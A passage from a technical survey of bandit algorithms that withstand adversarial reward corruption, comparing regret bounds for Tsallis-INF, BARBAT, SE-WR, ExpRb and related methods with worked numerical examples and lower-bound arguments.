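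A corrupted reward shifts these probabilities once, and SAMBA does not store it. The learner needs a number of rounds roughly proportional to the corruption to undo the shift. Liu, Wang and Fang prove regret of order K log T/Δ + C/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap. They call this asymptotically optimal, which is fair if the gap is constant, but in the example C/Δ is 10,000, no better than BARBAR. The guarantee also requires a step size below Δ/(r − Δ), where r is the best arm's mean reward, so choosing a safe value requires some knowledge of the gap. For r = 0.5 and Δ = 0.1, the limit is 0.25.

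Hu and Chen report in their survey of earlier work that CBARBAR, an algorithm by Xu and Li, has regret of the same form as BARBAT's. BARBAT was therefore probably not the first algorithm derived from BARBAR to remove the factor K, although Hu and Chen present it as the answer to the open question.

### Tsallis-INF and the best of both worlds

A different line of work had reached order C by starting from algorithms like Exp3, whose regret grows like √T even on easy problems. A best-of-both-worlds algorithm has regret of order log T when each arm's rewards follow a fixed distribution and order √T when an adversary chooses all the rewards, without being told which case applies. Some early versions started as ordinary bandit algorithms, tested for signs of manipulation, and switched permanently to a defensive mode if they found any. This switch gives little protection when the rewards are only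 slightly corrupted.

Zimmert and Seldin (2018), in *Tsallis-INF*, use a single rule throughout. Their algorithm works with losses and estimates each arm's total loss L. Since it sees only the arm it plays, it divides the observed loss by the probability of having played that arm, which makes the estimate right on average. In round t it then chooses the probabilities w that minimise

Σ wᵢLᵢ − √t Σ √wᵢ.

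The first sum favours arms with low losses, while the second spreads the probability across the arms. The solution is wᵢ = t/(4(Lᵢ − x)²), with x set so that the probabilities add up to 1.

This formula explores at about the right rate without estimating any gaps. After t clean rounds, an arm with gap Δ has a total loss about Δt higher than the best arm's, so its probability is about 1/(4Δ²t). For a gap of 0.1, that is 0.25% at round 10,000. Summed over T rounds, these probabilities give about log T/(4Δ²) plays of the arm and a regret of log T/(4Δ), the same order as UCB. No arm's probability reaches zero, and the regret stays within about 2√(KT), plus smaller terms, on any sequence of losses.

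UCB has no such protection, and an adversary can exploit this without changing the gaps. In one of Zimmert and Seldin's simulations, the arms' average losses rose and fell by the same amount, so the gaps between them stayed fixed. UCB and Thompson sampling had almost linear regret, while Tsallis-INF's regret remained logarithmic.

With corruption, the regret of Tsallis-INF on the altered losses is of order R + √(CR), where R is the sum of log T/Δ over the bad arms. Measuring regret on the true losses instead adds at most 2C, so the bound becomes order R + C. This has the same corruption term as BARBAT's bound and one fewer logarithmic factor. *Improved Analysis of the Tsallis-INF Algorithm in Stochastically Constrained Adversarial Bandits* (Masoudian and Seldin, 2021) sharpened the bound for large corruption budgets. In the ten-arm example over a million rounds, its analysis reduces the logarithmic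 factor inside the square root from log T, about 13.8, to about 4.6.

| Algorithm | Regret without corruption | Corruption term | Ten arms, gaps of 0.1, C = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layered race | Σ log² T/Δ | KC Σ 1/Δ | 900,000 |
| BARBAR | Σ log² T/Δ | KC | 10,000 |
| BARBAT | Σ log² T/Δ | C | 1,000 |
| SAMBA | K log T/Δ | C/Δ | 10,000 |
| Tsallis-INF | Σ log T/Δ | C | 1,000 |

Tsallis-INF has the best theoretical guarantees. Its proof assumes a single best arm, but Zimmert and Seldin saw no harm from ties in their experiments, and Ito notes that later work extended similar bounds to several best arms. Hu and Chen object that the algorithm has to solve an optimisation problem in every round and is hard to split across batches or machines. For an ordinary bandit, the computation seems modest because the only unknown is a single number. The objection is stronger when each action is a combination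 of several arms.

### What logarithmic regret costs

The two indistinguishable arms force a loss of order C only if regret is measured in true rewards. For regret measured in altered rewards, Lykouris and colleagues prove a lower bound that applies to any learner with logarithmic regret when nobody attacks. Their argument relies on how rarely such a learner rechecks an arm it estimates to be worse.

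Suppose the first of two arms has mean reward 0.5 − Δ and the second has mean reward 0.5, where Δ is a constant no larger than 1/6. A learner with logarithmic regret plays the first arm at most order log T/Δ² times in the whole game. We can divide a long stretch of the game into order log T intervals, each running from some round S to round 3S. In at least one of these intervals, the learner therefore plays the first arm only about 1/Δ² times on average, a number that does not grow with T.

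The adversary picks that interval. It makes the first arm better, with a true mean reward of 0.5 + Δ, but lowers that mean to 0.5 − Δ for the first S rounds and then stops. From round S to round 3S, the learner could discover that the first arm is better. But it tries that arm only a handful of times, and with some fixed probability those few rewards look just like the earlier ones. The learner then plays the wrong arm for nearly all of the 2S rounds and incurs regret of about 2ΔS.

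On the altered rewards, the learner had gained about ΔS in the first S rounds by avoiding an arm whose rewards were low at the time. That leaves a net loss of about ΔS against a budget of about 2ΔS, so the loss is of order C. For any 0 < ε < ε′ < 1, some budget between T^ε and T^ε′ causes such a loss, though the proof does not cover every value of C. Lykouris and colleagues also show that the loss is still nearly linear in C when the clean regret is allowed to be slightly worse, up to but not including log² T.

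This lower bound is compatible with the √(CR) bound of Tsallis-INF, which has logarithmic clean regret, because the lower bound holds with some fixed probability, while the Tsallis-INF bound concerns pseudo-regret, an average over all runs. In runs where the learner detects the change in time, it keeps the ΔS it gained earlier, and those gains offset the losses in runs where it doesn't. Zimmert and Seldin acknowledge this limitation of a pseudo-regret bound, citing a proof by Auer and Chiang that no algorithm can combine the best clean pseudo-regret with the best high-probability guarantee against an arbitrary adversary.

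### Why altered losses give a square root

The effect of corruption is easiest to isolate in prediction with expert advice, where the learner follows one of N experts (the arms) each round and then sees every expert's loss. Amir, Attias and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction with Corrupted Expert Advice*, found that the best possible regret on the true losses is of order (log N)/Δ + C, with no dependence on T. The standard multiplicative weights algorithm achieves this without knowing C or Δ. It weights each expert by exp(−ηL), where L is the expert's total loss so far and the step size η shrinks like 1/√t.

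Online mirror descent, a close relative, multiplies each loss by the step size in force when the loss arrived, so early losses permanently count for more than late ones. The two algorithms perform almost equally well without corruption, but Amir and colleagues prove that mirror descent can lose order C/Δ under attack.

A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the attacker puts the best expert behind by C = 1,000 in the first 1,000 rounds, and the true gap is Δ = 0.1. Multiplicative weights recovers the deficit in about 10,000 rounds, losing 0.1 in each, or 1,000 in total. Mirror descent gives the later evidence so little weight that it needs about C/Δ² = 100,000 rounds and loses about 10,000 in total.

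Ito analysed the same version of multiplicative weights but measured regret on the altered losses. He proved a regret bound of order log N/Δ + √(C log N/Δ) and a matching lower bound. For bandits, his lower bound is K/Δ + √(CK/Δ) as long as this is less than √(KT), and the upper bound for Tsallis-INF is within a logarithmic factor of it. Ito suspects that the lower bound is loose, rather than the upper bound.

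The upper bounds rest on the self-bounding condition, which Zimmert and Seldin introduced. Let S be the expected number of rounds in which the learner does not play the best arm. The condition requires that, for any algorithm,

regret ≥ ΔS − C.

In other words, regret is at least Δ times the number of wrong plays, minus C. Uncorrupted rewards satisfy this condition with C = 0. If an adversary changes the rewards by at most C in total, the condition holds with 2C in place of C, because the regrets computed from the original and corrupted rewards differ by at most 2C.

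The algorithms also guarantee that regret is at most about √(AS), where A is of order log N for experts and K log T for bandits. A learner that rarely plays a wrong arm therefore has little regret, even on losses that an adversary has altered. Combined with the earlier inequality, this bounds the regret in two cases. If S is at most 2C/Δ, the regret is at most √(2AC/Δ). If S is larger, the discount is less than half of ΔS, so the regret is at least ΔS/2. Since the regret is also at most √(AS), S is at most 4A/Δ² and the regret is at most 2A/Δ. In both cases the regret is at most of order A/Δ + √(AC/Δ), and the learner does not need to know which case applies.

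For the lower bound, Ito's adversary shrinks the best arm's lead from Δ to a smaller positive gap Δ′ for about C/Δ rounds. This takes less than Δ of corruption per round, and so at most C in total. With K = 10 arms, Δ = 0.1 and C = 1,000, the adversary's best choice is Δ′ = √(ΔK/C), or about 0.032, for 10,000 rounds. Any learner needs about that long to find the best of ten arms when its lead is only 0.032. Ignoring constants, the learner plays wrong arms for most of those rounds and incurs regret of K/Δ′, about 316, on the altered losses.

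Each of those roughly 10,000 wrong plays adds 0.1 to the regret on the true losses, compared with 0.032 on the altered losses, for a total of 1,000, which is C. The square-root bound and the linear bound therefore describe the same mistakes, measured on different losses. A bound of order R + √(CR) on the altered losses implies one of order R + C on the true losses, because √(CR) is at most (C + R)/2 and the conversion adds at most 2C. The reverse does not hold, so Ito regards the square-root bound as the stronger result, even where the true losses are what matters in practice.

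## A known budget against an attacker who sees the choice

An attacker that must commit before the learner draws its arm wastes much of its budget C on arms the learner does not play. BARBAR, BARBAT and Tsallis-INF all depend on this waste, and BARBAT and Tsallis-INF lose only order C regardless of the number of arms, K. If the attacker sees the arm first, it can avoid this waste by corrupting feedback only when the learner plays the arm it wants to hide. The unavoidable loss rises from order C to order KC, even for a learner that knows C exactly.

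Suppose a BARBAR epoch has 10,000 rounds, one arm is played about 100 times at random, and the attacker has a corruption budget of 50. A weak adversary can shift that arm's average reward by only about 0.005, because about 99% of its changes to the arm's rewards fall in rounds when the arm isn't played. A strong adversary can change the rewards only when the arm is played, subtracting 0.5 each time, which shifts the average by 0.5.

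Liu and colleagues prove that in linear bandits, any deterministic algorithm has the worse regret rate of the strong-adversary setting, even when the adversary is weak.

### Hiding one arm among ten

Suppose that one of ten arms gives a reward of 0.75 in every round and the other nine give 0.25. The learner knows this and knows that the attacker's budget is 100, but does not know which arm is the good one. Whenever the learner plays the good arm, the attacker lowers the reward to 0.25. Each such play uses 0.5 of the budget, so the attacker can make the good arm look like the others for its first 200 plays. The learner can do no better than play one arm 201 times, then the next, until one of them gives 0.75.

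The good arm is equally likely to be anywhere in this order, so on average the learner tries 4.5 bad arms first. It makes about 900 wrong plays and loses 0.5 on each, for a total loss of about 450. If it played the arms in rotation instead, it would play all nine bad arms about 200 times each before identifying the good one, and lose about 900. In a game of a million rounds, giving up the search would lose far more than either method.

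A weak adversary that follows the same plan has to lower the good arm in every round, because it does not know when the learner will play it. Its 100 units last 200 rounds. A learner that picks arms at random plays a bad one nine times in ten, so it loses about 90. Moving all ten arms to 0.5 would make the budget last 400 rounds and raise the loss to 180. With 100 arms instead of ten, the loss under the original plan rises from 90 to 99 against the weak adversary and from 450 to 4,950 against the strong one.

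The strong adversary's result does not depend on the size of the gap. With a gap of Δ, the attacker can hide the best arm for C/Δ plays, the learner tries (K − 1)/2 bad arms on average before finding it, and each wrong play loses Δ. Multiplying these three quantities cancels the gap and gives C(K − 1)/2. A smaller gap lets the attacker hide the arm for longer, but each wrong play loses less.

Wang and colleagues prove the Ω(KC) bound using one arm with a small positive reward and others with zero reward. They measure the loss at a round when the learner cannot yet know the true rewards of at least half the arms, which in the example gives a loss of 400 instead of 450. They credit the original bound to *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2020), which studies linear rewards. The bound needs a horizon longer than KC, because an attacker with a larger budget can hide the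 best arm for most rounds.

Ordinary noise also forces a loss of order √(KT) on some problem, so no learner can guarantee less than order √(KT) + KC. Wang and colleagues also state a gap-dependent version, which replaces √(KT) with the sum of log T/Δ over the bad arms. That version describes the limit as T grows, where any fixed KC becomes negligible compared with log T, so it adds to ordinary bandit theory only if the budget C grows with T.

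### Widening every interval

When each arm's mean reward is fixed, a simple algorithm called SE-WR (successive elimination with wide confidence radius) matches these bounds. It is arm elimination with each arm's confidence interval widened by C/N after N plays of that arm. Lykouris and colleagues had used the same widening against a weak adversary, and Wang and colleagues show that it also works against a strong one.

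The learner plays every remaining arm once per pass. After N passes, chance can have moved an arm's average by about √(L/N), where L is log(2KT/δ) and δ is the failure probability the learner accepts. The attacker can have moved it by another C/N. The learner therefore discards an arm only when its average is below the highest average by at least

2(√(L/N) + C/N).

With probability at least 1 − δ, the best arm survives. A bad arm with gap Δ is eliminated by the time N reaches 64L/Δ² + 8C/Δ. At that point random noise and the attacker can each have shifted an arm's average by at most Δ/8, so every average is within Δ/4 of its true mean. The best arm's average is then at least Δ/2 above the bad arm's, and the elimination threshold has also shrunk to Δ/2.

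Each play of the bad arm loses Δ, so the arm adds at most 64L/Δ + 8C to the regret. With δ = K/T, the total over all bad arms is of order Σ log T/Δ + KC. Lykouris and colleagues had allowed for corruption to cause order C/Δ² plays of each bad arm, which gives regret of order C/Δ per arm. The improvement to order C comes entirely from counting plays more carefully.

Widening the intervals increases the learner's loss even when nobody attacks. In the ten-arm example over a million rounds, L is about 28. With ordinary intervals and no attacker, the learner discards the nine bad arms after about 450 plays each and loses about 2,000. With intervals widened for C = 100 and still no attacker, it needs about 1,100 plays each and loses about 5,000. If an attacker hides the best arm for its first 200 plays, the loss rises to about 6,300, so most of the increase from 2,000 comes from the wider intervals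 rather than the attack.

Against a budget of 100 units, the wider intervals only delay the learner. If rewards must stay between 0 and 1, an attacker needs about 170 units to make ordinary elimination discard the best arm, much as in the earlier example with two ads. The wider intervals help once the budget is large enough to do this, because ordinary elimination can then lose 0.5 in nearly every remaining round.

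Wang and colleagues tested SE-WR on ten arms with means from 0.9 down to 0.45, over 200,000 rounds, against the attack by Jun and colleagues. They report sublinear regret at budgets of 3,000, 6,000 and 9,000, where the two-copy race of Lykouris and colleagues did poorly. The published rule could not have produced the result at 9,000. If the learner keeps all ten arms, each gets 20,000 plays, and the 2C/N term alone is still 0.9 at the end, twice the largest gap. No attack within the budget could widen the observed gap enough to reach the threshold, so the learner would discard nothing and incur regret of about 45,000. The experiment presumably used narrower intervals.

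### When to stop eliminating

Wang and colleagues also obtain bounds that do not depend on the gaps. To do this, they have the learner stop testing after a set number of plays per arm and then play the surviving arms equally until the game ends.

To find the right number, fix a small gap g. Arms with larger gaps leave after order L/g² + C/g plays, and together add at most order KL/g + KC to the regret. Arms with smaller gaps may survive, but playing them costs at most g per round, or gT in all. The sum is smallest when g = √(KL/T), which means stopping after

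T/K + C√(T/(KL))

plays of each surviving arm. The regret is then of order √(KT log T) + KC, which matches the lower bound up to a logarithm.

The regret bound depends little on the stopping rule. The same division into large and small gaps bounds the regret of SE-WR when it keeps eliminating arms to the end, and further elimination can remove only bad arms as long as the confidence intervals hold. In the experiments without an attacker, the two stopping variants had the highest regret of the algorithms compared, because they kept playing mediocre arms that had survived elimination. Wang and colleagues say they developed these variants partly for theoretical interest and partly as components for learners that do not know C.

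The other variant stops after T/K plays and has regret of order √(KT(log T + C)). Because C multiplies T inside the square root, this bound is weaker than √(KT log T) + KC whenever C is below T/K, ignoring logarithms. Above that level, both bounds are at least of order T and so are uninformative. The multiplicative form is useful only as one of those components.

A regret bound with a factor of K gives no guarantee when the learner has infinitely many arms, such as all prices between 0 and 1. *Robust Lipschitz Bandits to Adversarial Corruptions* (2023) studies this case, assuming that similar arms have similar mean rewards. Its learner also widens its intervals to allow for a known C. When the problem is effectively one-dimensional, the corruption adds order √(CT) to the regret, and a matching lower bound applies even to learners that know C.

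The ten-arm argument suggests where √(CT) comes from. A grid of prices spaced r apart has about 1/r arms, so an attacker can force a loss of about C/r. A coarser grid reduces this loss because it has fewer arms, but its best price can be worse than the true best by about r per round, or rT in total. The two losses balance at r = √(C/T), where each is √(CT). For C = 100 and a million rounds, √(CT) is 10,000.

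### Rewards with no fixed means

Elimination assumes that an arm that has given low rewards will keep giving them. *Adversarial Bandits with Corruptions* (Yang, Hajiesmaili and colleagues, 2020) drops this assumption. An adversary sets every arm's reward for every round before the game starts, in any pattern. A separate attacker then watches the learner's choices and alters the feedback the learner observes. In one example, a network routes traffic along paths whose delays change unpredictably, while an attacker detects which path carries the packets and floods it with dummy traffic.

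Exp3 is a natural starting point. It keeps a weight for each arm, initially 1. With probability 1 − η it draws an arm in proportion to the weights, and with a small probability η it picks one uniformly at random, so every arm's probability p is at least η/K. Like Tsallis-INF, it estimates rewards by importance weighting, dividing the observed reward by p for the arm it played and assigning zero to every other arm. It then multiplies the played arm's weight by exp(η/K × estimate).

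If an arm's reward is 0.75 and Exp3 plays it with probability 1%, Exp3 multiplies the reward by 100 when it plays the arm, to make up for the rounds when it doesn't. It estimates the reward as 75 about once in a hundred rounds and as zero otherwise, which averages 0.75 per round.

A strong adversary can exploit this. Over 10,000 rounds, the learner plays the arm about 100 times. If the attacker replaces the reward with zero each time, it uses 75 units of corruption and removes 7,500 from the arm's estimated total, which falls to zero. Di and Gu, who study the same problem with linear rewards, describe this effect as amplifying each unit of corruption by 1/p. A weak adversary gets no such amplification because it has to lower the reward before the draw. Only one change in a hundred receives the large weight, so each unit of corruption removes one unit from the estimate on average.

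The 2C conversion between regret on the altered and the true rewards protects Exp3 and Tsallis-INF from a weak adversary, but the same arithmetic shows that it fails against a strong one. The conversion requires a budget that counts the largest change in every round. A strong adversary that plans to set an arm's reward to zero whenever the learner plays it takes 7,500 from the arm's total over the 10,000 rounds but uses only 75 units of budget. Small regret on the altered rewards is then little evidence of small regret on the true ones.

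Yang and colleagues suggest that Tsallis-INF, which does not require knowing C, should do better than their own algorithm when the gaps between arms stay fixed. That can hold only for a weak adversary, since algorithms of this kind do not work against attackers who see which arm was chosen, as Wang and colleagues note.

### How ExpRb compensates

ExpRb, the algorithm of Yang and colleagues, adds a bonus δ to some of the rewards it observes to make up for what an attacker may have taken. A learner that knows the budget C sets the algorithm's robustness parameter γ to C. For each arm, ExpRb stores a number q, initially 1, which roughly tracks the lowest probability at which the learner has played the arm. Each round goes as follows.

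1. Compute the probabilities from the weights as in Exp3, and draw an arm. Call its probability p.
2. Observe the reward, which the attacker may have altered, and set δ = 0.
3. If p is below the arm's q, set δ = min{γ(1 − p/q), 1}.
4. In that case, also lower q to p or to (1 − 1/γ)q, whichever is higher.
5. Estimate the arm's reward as (observed reward + δ)/p and every other arm's as zero, then update the weights as in Exp3.

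The formula in step 3 comes from the worst case. If the learner has never played an arm with a probability below q, an attacker with budget C can have removed at most C/q from the arm's estimated total. When the probability drops to p, that maximum rises to C/p, so the learner needs to add the difference, C/p − C/q. With γ = C, this difference equals γ(1 − p/q)/p, which is the bonus after division by p.

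Suppose γ = 100 and an arm's probability falls from 0.1 to 0.0995. The possible damage rises from 1,000 to about 1,005. The bonus is 100 × 0.005 = 0.5, and dividing it by 0.0995 adds about 5 to the estimate. If the probability later returns to 0.1 and falls to 0.0995 again, the learner adds nothing, because it has already added the bonus for that level. Without this memory, the learner would add a bonus every time the probability fell, and the arm's estimate would soon be far too high.

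Step 3 caps the bonus at 1 because rewards lie between 0 and 1. The attacker can take at most 1 in any round, so a bonus of 1 covers the whole loss. When the cap applies, step 4 lowers q only part of the way and leaves the rest of the drop for later plays. The cap matters most at the start. With ten equally likely arms, q has to fall from 1 to 0.1, but with γ = 100 it can fall by at most 1% per play, so each arm gets the full bonus on roughly its first 230 plays.

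With γ = C, the bonuses cover all but at most C of what the attacker could have removed from an arm's estimated total. This shortfall arises because q starts at 1. The attacker gains much less by raising the rewards of bad arms, because those changes affect only rewards the learner has observed and so can conceal at most C of regret.

The bonuses distort the learning even when nobody attacks. Their sum for one arm is at most γ log(1/q), and q never falls below η/K, so over all arms they total at most γK log(K/η). For ten arms, C = 100 and a million rounds, this bound is about 7,600. Adding the usual regret of Exp3 gives a total regret of order √(KT log K) + KC log T, whether measured on the true or the altered rewards.

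| Algorithm | Rewards | Regret with C known | Ten arms, gaps of 0.5, C = 100, a million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SE-WR | fixed means | Σ log T/Δ + KC | 1,200 |
| SE-WR, first stopping rule | fixed means | √(KT log T) + KC | 12,800 |
| SE-WR, second stopping rule | fixed means | √(KT(log T + C)) | 33,700 |
| ExpRb | any sequence | √(KT log K) + KC log T | 18,600 |

These figures ignore constants. ExpRb's figure is higher than SE-WR's partly because ExpRb cannot use the gap, which may not exist when rewards are arbitrary.

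Yang and colleagues simulated an attacker that sets the best arm's reward to zero whenever the learner plays it, until the budget runs out. Exp3's regret became much worse once the budget reached about √T, while ExpRb withstood larger budgets. Ma and Zhou's attack misled ExpRb, but this does not contradict ExpRb's guarantee, because the attack's total change to the losses exceeded γ even when γ was set to T^0.9, about 251,000.

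### The lower bound missing from the paper

The abstract of *Adversarial Bandits with Corruptions* (Yang and colleagues, NeurIPS 2020) claims a lower bound for learners that know the corruption budget C and calls ExpRb's regret tight. The published paper and its appendix prove a lower bound only for budget-agnostic learners. The peer reviews released by NeurIPS describe a bound of order √T + C for learners that know C, so the submitted version evidently contained such a bound.

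The ten-arm argument can be used in place of the missing bound. An adversary that may choose any rewards can choose 0.75 for one arm and 0.25 for the others in every round, so the Ω(KC) bound applies to ExpRb as well. The √(KT) bound also applies, since the adversary can draw rewards at random from fixed distributions. ExpRb is therefore within logarithmic factors of the best possible regret. The missing √T + C bound would have supported only a weaker claim, because it does not show that regret must grow with the number of arms.

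## When the learner does not know the budget

SE-WR and ExpRb both need a value for C, but an advertising platform cannot know how many false clicks a rival has paid for. Against a weak adversary, BARBAR and its successors don't need this value. Against a strong adversary, no algorithm can keep its usual regret without knowing C. A budget about the size of an algorithm's clean regret (its regret when nobody attacks) is enough to make it fail, so an attacker needs a smaller budget against a better learner.

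### A budget the size of the clean regret

Suppose an algorithm guarantees regret of at most 1,000 over a million uncorrupted rounds. Arm 1 always gives a reward of 0.5, and arm 2 always gives 0.25. Each play of arm 2 adds 0.25 to the regret, so the algorithm plays it at most 4,000 times.

Now suppose that arm 2's true reward is 0.75, and the attacker lowers it to 0.25 whenever the learner plays that arm. The learner gets the same feedback as before, so it again plays arm 2 at most 4,000 times. Each of those plays requires a change of 0.5, so the total corruption is at most 2,000. The learner spends at least 996,000 rounds on the worse arm and loses about 249,000 in reward.

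The attacker uses the oracle attack, but the argument relies only on the algorithm's guarantee. The required budget can also be closer to 1,000. If arm 2 has a reward of 0.6 but the attacker makes it appear to be 0, the learner plays it at most 2,000 times. The attack then requires at most 1,200 in corruption, and the learner's regret is about 100,000.

Against a learner that randomises, the first disguise would cost a weak adversary 500,000.

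Knowing the budget C tells the learner how much clean regret to accept. If SE-WR is given C = 2,000, it widens its intervals so much that it cannot discard an arm that looks worse by 0.25 until it has played each arm at least 16,000 times. Its regret on clean rewards is therefore at least 4,000, which is more than the example allows. A learner that knows C is zero can avoid this regret, but one that does not know C has to settle on a single level of clean regret, and that level limits the attacks it can survive.

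### What each version assumes

The example doubles the rewards used in a proof from *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*. The theorem proved there applies to any algorithm whose clean regret is at most R with probability 1 − δ, provided R is at most T/16. An attacker with a budget of 2R can then force regret of order T with the same probability. Although the paper studies linear rewards, the proof uses two arms with unrelated rewards, so it applies to ordinary bandits too.

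Many algorithms guarantee a bound only on their average regret, which weakens the conclusion slightly. If the average is at most 1,000, the learner plays arm 2 more than 8,000 times in at most half of all runs. An attacker's budget of 4,000 is therefore enough in at least half of all runs.

Yang and colleagues assume that the algorithm's average regret is of order √T on every two-armed problem. For any ε between 0 and 1/8, they show that an attacker with a budget of order T^(1/2+2ε) can force regret of order T^(1−ε) with high probability. With ε = 0.1 and a million rounds, the budget is about 16,000 and the regret about 250,000, ignoring constants. They treat the altered rewards as what the learner receives, but the attack in their theorem is on ordinary bandits with fixed means.

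Yang and colleagues conclude that a robust algorithm must at least know that an attacker exists, and leave open whether it must also know the budget. The two worlds above mostly answer that question. An attacker may change nothing and leave the rewards clean, so the learner gains very little from knowing that one exists. Any algorithm whose clean regret is sublinear in T can be ruined by a budget that is also sublinear in T.

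*Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) shows that a budget of order R/d is enough when rewards depend on d unknown numbers. In the simplest case, these numbers are the average rewards of d separate arms. Suppose that one of ten arms has an average reward of 0.5, the rest average 0.25, and R is 1,000. The learner can make up to 4,000 wrong plays, shared among nine arms, so at least one of those arms gets no more than 444 plays on average. An attacker who knows the algorithm can work out which arm that is. If its true average reward is 0.75, hiding this uses about 222 of the attacker's budget on average, compared with 2,000 when there were only two arms.

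This version implies that a learner can withstand a budget of C only if its clean regret is at least of order dC. With separate arms, this is KC, the same amount that SE-WR's wider intervals add to its regret.

### The trade-off between exponents

Wang and colleagues use the theorem to rule out families of guarantees. Suppose an algorithm's regret is at most of order T^α + C^β. Its clean regret is then of order T^α, so a budget C of that order can force regret of order T. The guarantee can then hold only if (T^α)^β is at least of order T, which means β must be at least 1/α.

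With α = ½, the usual rate for hard problems, β must be at least 2. Allowing clean regret of order T^(2/3) could in principle lower β to 1.5. Over a million rounds, this would raise clean regret from about 1,000 to about 10,000, and the budget an attacker needs to ruin the learner would also rise tenfold.

If an algorithm has logarithmic regret without corruption, a strong adversary with a budget C of order log T can force its regret to order T. No fixed power of log T grows as fast as T, so the algorithm cannot also have a guarantee like BARBAR's against a strong adversary, even with C² or C¹⁰ in place of C.

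For bounds of the form T^α C^β, the same calculation gives T^α × T^(αβ) ≥ T, so β must be at least 1/α − 1. The best possible bounds of this form include C√T and √C × T^(2/3).

### Guessing the budget

The simplest approach is to run SE-WR with a guess G in place of the true budget C. The regret is of order √(KT) + KG, up to logarithmic factors, if C is at most G, but the attacker may force regret of order T if C is larger. Wang and colleagues try to avoid this abrupt jump with two algorithms that consider many possible budgets.

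The first, PE-WR, works in phases that double in length. In each phase it plays every remaining arm equally often, computes fresh averages, and eliminates arms using an interval widened to allow for an assumed budget. This budget starts at √T/K and later halves with each phase. PE-WR therefore allows for the most corruption at the start, when the attacker could do lasting damage with few changes.

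With two arms and a million rounds, the assumed budget starts at 500. An attacker with C = 100 can do little until the phase in which each arm gets 4,096 plays, when the assumed budget falls to 64. The attacker may then be able to make the learner discard the best arm, but only if the other arm's mean reward is within about 2 × (100 − 64)/4,096, or 0.018, of the best arm's. Over the remaining 984,000 rounds, a gap of that size adds about 17,000 to the regret.

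A larger budget exceeds the assumed one in an earlier phase, when each arm has been played fewer times. The possible error per round therefore grows roughly like C²/T, and the total loss like C². Wang and colleagues prove a regret bound of order √(KT) + KC², up to logarithmic factors.

PE-WR adapts an algorithm for linear rewards from *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*. That paper simulated the original robust algorithm with 50 arms, 40,000 rounds and an attack budget of 150. It delayed the attack until the assumed budget fell below the true one, because attacking earlier would have wasted the budget. Two standard algorithms, attacked from the start, had about the same average regret as the robust one. But in their worst two runs out of ten, their regret was still growing linearly at the end, while the robust algorithm's had levelled off.

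The second algorithm, MS-SE-WR, runs about log₂ T copies of SE-WR, with guesses of 2, 4, 8 and so on for the budget C. A master algorithm treats the copies as arms of another bandit and learns which one earns the most. If C is 100, the best copy is the one that uses 128. The master does not need C as an input, but it has to use rounds trying the other copies.

The regret is of order KC√T when the master algorithm is CORRAL, and of order √(KC) × T^(2/3) when it is EXP3.P, a variant of Exp3. (The theorem by Wang and colleagues swaps the two names, which conflicts with their lemma about CORRAL.) Both bounds have the best possible exponents for C and T under the multiplicative trade-off.

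The following figures are for two arms and a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Method | C = 1 | C = 100 | C = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SE-WR, told C | 1,400 | 1,600 | 3,400 |
| SE-WR, guess of 500 | 2,400 | 2,400 | no guarantee |
| SE-WR, guess of 5,000 | 11,400 | 11,400 | 11,400 |
| PE-WR | 1,400 | 21,400 | no guarantee |
| MS-SE-WR with CORRAL | 2,000 | 200,000 | no guarantee |
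| MS-SE-WR with EXP3.P | 14,100 | 141,000 | 447,000 |

At C = 100, the corruption term is about 200 for a learner that knows C and about 20,000 for PE-WR. The fixed guess of 500 shows that most of this hundredfold difference is avoidable. The requirement that β be at least 2 comes from budgets near √T, where the attacker can force regret of order T, so it does not show that a budget of 100 must cause regret close to 100².

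The fixed guesses have better worst-case guarantees than the two more complex algorithms at nearly every budget in the table. *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* left open how far the extra C² term could be avoided for budgets between T^(1/4) and √T (about 32 to 1,000 here). When the number of dimensions is fixed, running the paper's known-budget algorithm with a guess near √T avoids this term, up to logarithmic factors.

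The learner has to choose a guess for the budget, because no algorithm can combine the clean regret in the second row with the protection in the third.

### Prices and other continuous choices

Not knowing the budget can increase regret more when the feedback is less informative. In posted pricing, a seller names a price and sees only whether the buyer accepts. A price above the buyer's valuation loses the whole sale, while a price below it loses the difference. In *Corruption-Robust Lipschitz Contextual Search*, Zuo (2023) lets an attacker see the price and then flip the buyer's answer in up to C rounds.

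The two worlds now differ in the buyer's valuation, which is either 0.5 or 1. If it is 0.5, every price above 0.5 loses the seller 0.5, so a seller with clean regret R charges more than 0.5 at most 2R times. If it is 1, the attacker reports "no sale" whenever the price is above 0.5, so the seller sees the same feedback as in the first world. This takes at most 2R lies, and the seller loses at least 0.5 in almost every round.

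This is a serious problem for good pricing algorithms. When every buyer has the same valuation, the best clean regret is only of order log log T, which is about 2.6 for a million rounds. An attacker may therefore need only a few false responses.

Zuo's own algorithm handles differing products, assuming that similar products have similar valuations. It groups them and narrows down a price range for each group. Once a range is narrow, the seller charges its lower end but occasionally checks the upper end. A sale at the upper end suggests that the range is too low, so the seller restarts the search for that group.

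The seller has to decide how often to check. Checking every τ visits loses up to about T/τ in missed sales. Each lie can keep a price too low for about τ visits, so C lies can lose the seller up to about Cτ. Suppose products differ in one feature and C is 100. Over a million rounds, a seller that knows C checks every 100 visits and loses about 10,000 from checking and another 10,000 from lies. A seller that doesn't know C checks every 1,000 visits, which reduces the loss from checking to about 1,000 but raises the possible loss from lies to about 100,000.

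Zuo shows that a seller with the best regret rate in the absence of corruption cannot improve the factor multiplying the corruption budget C in a bound that holds for all budgets. With one feature, that factor is √T. Even if the seller knows the distribution from which the adversary draws its budget, the adversary can force an average loss of order √(CT), where C is now the average budget.

*Robust Lipschitz Bandits to Adversarial Corruptions* proves a similar result for learners that observe numerical rewards and choose from infinitely many arms. An attacker with a budget of order R/4^z can force linear regret with probability at least one half, where z is the effective dimension of the problem. The attacker benefits when the best arm could be in more places, as it did with ten arms instead of two.

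The same paper also uses CORRAL to select among guessed budgets. In one dimension, this gives regret of order √C × T^(2/3), or about 100,000 for C = 100 and a million rounds. The bound for a learner that knows C is about 20,000. Both figures ignore constants and logarithms.

### A hidden budget when the attack is fixed in advance

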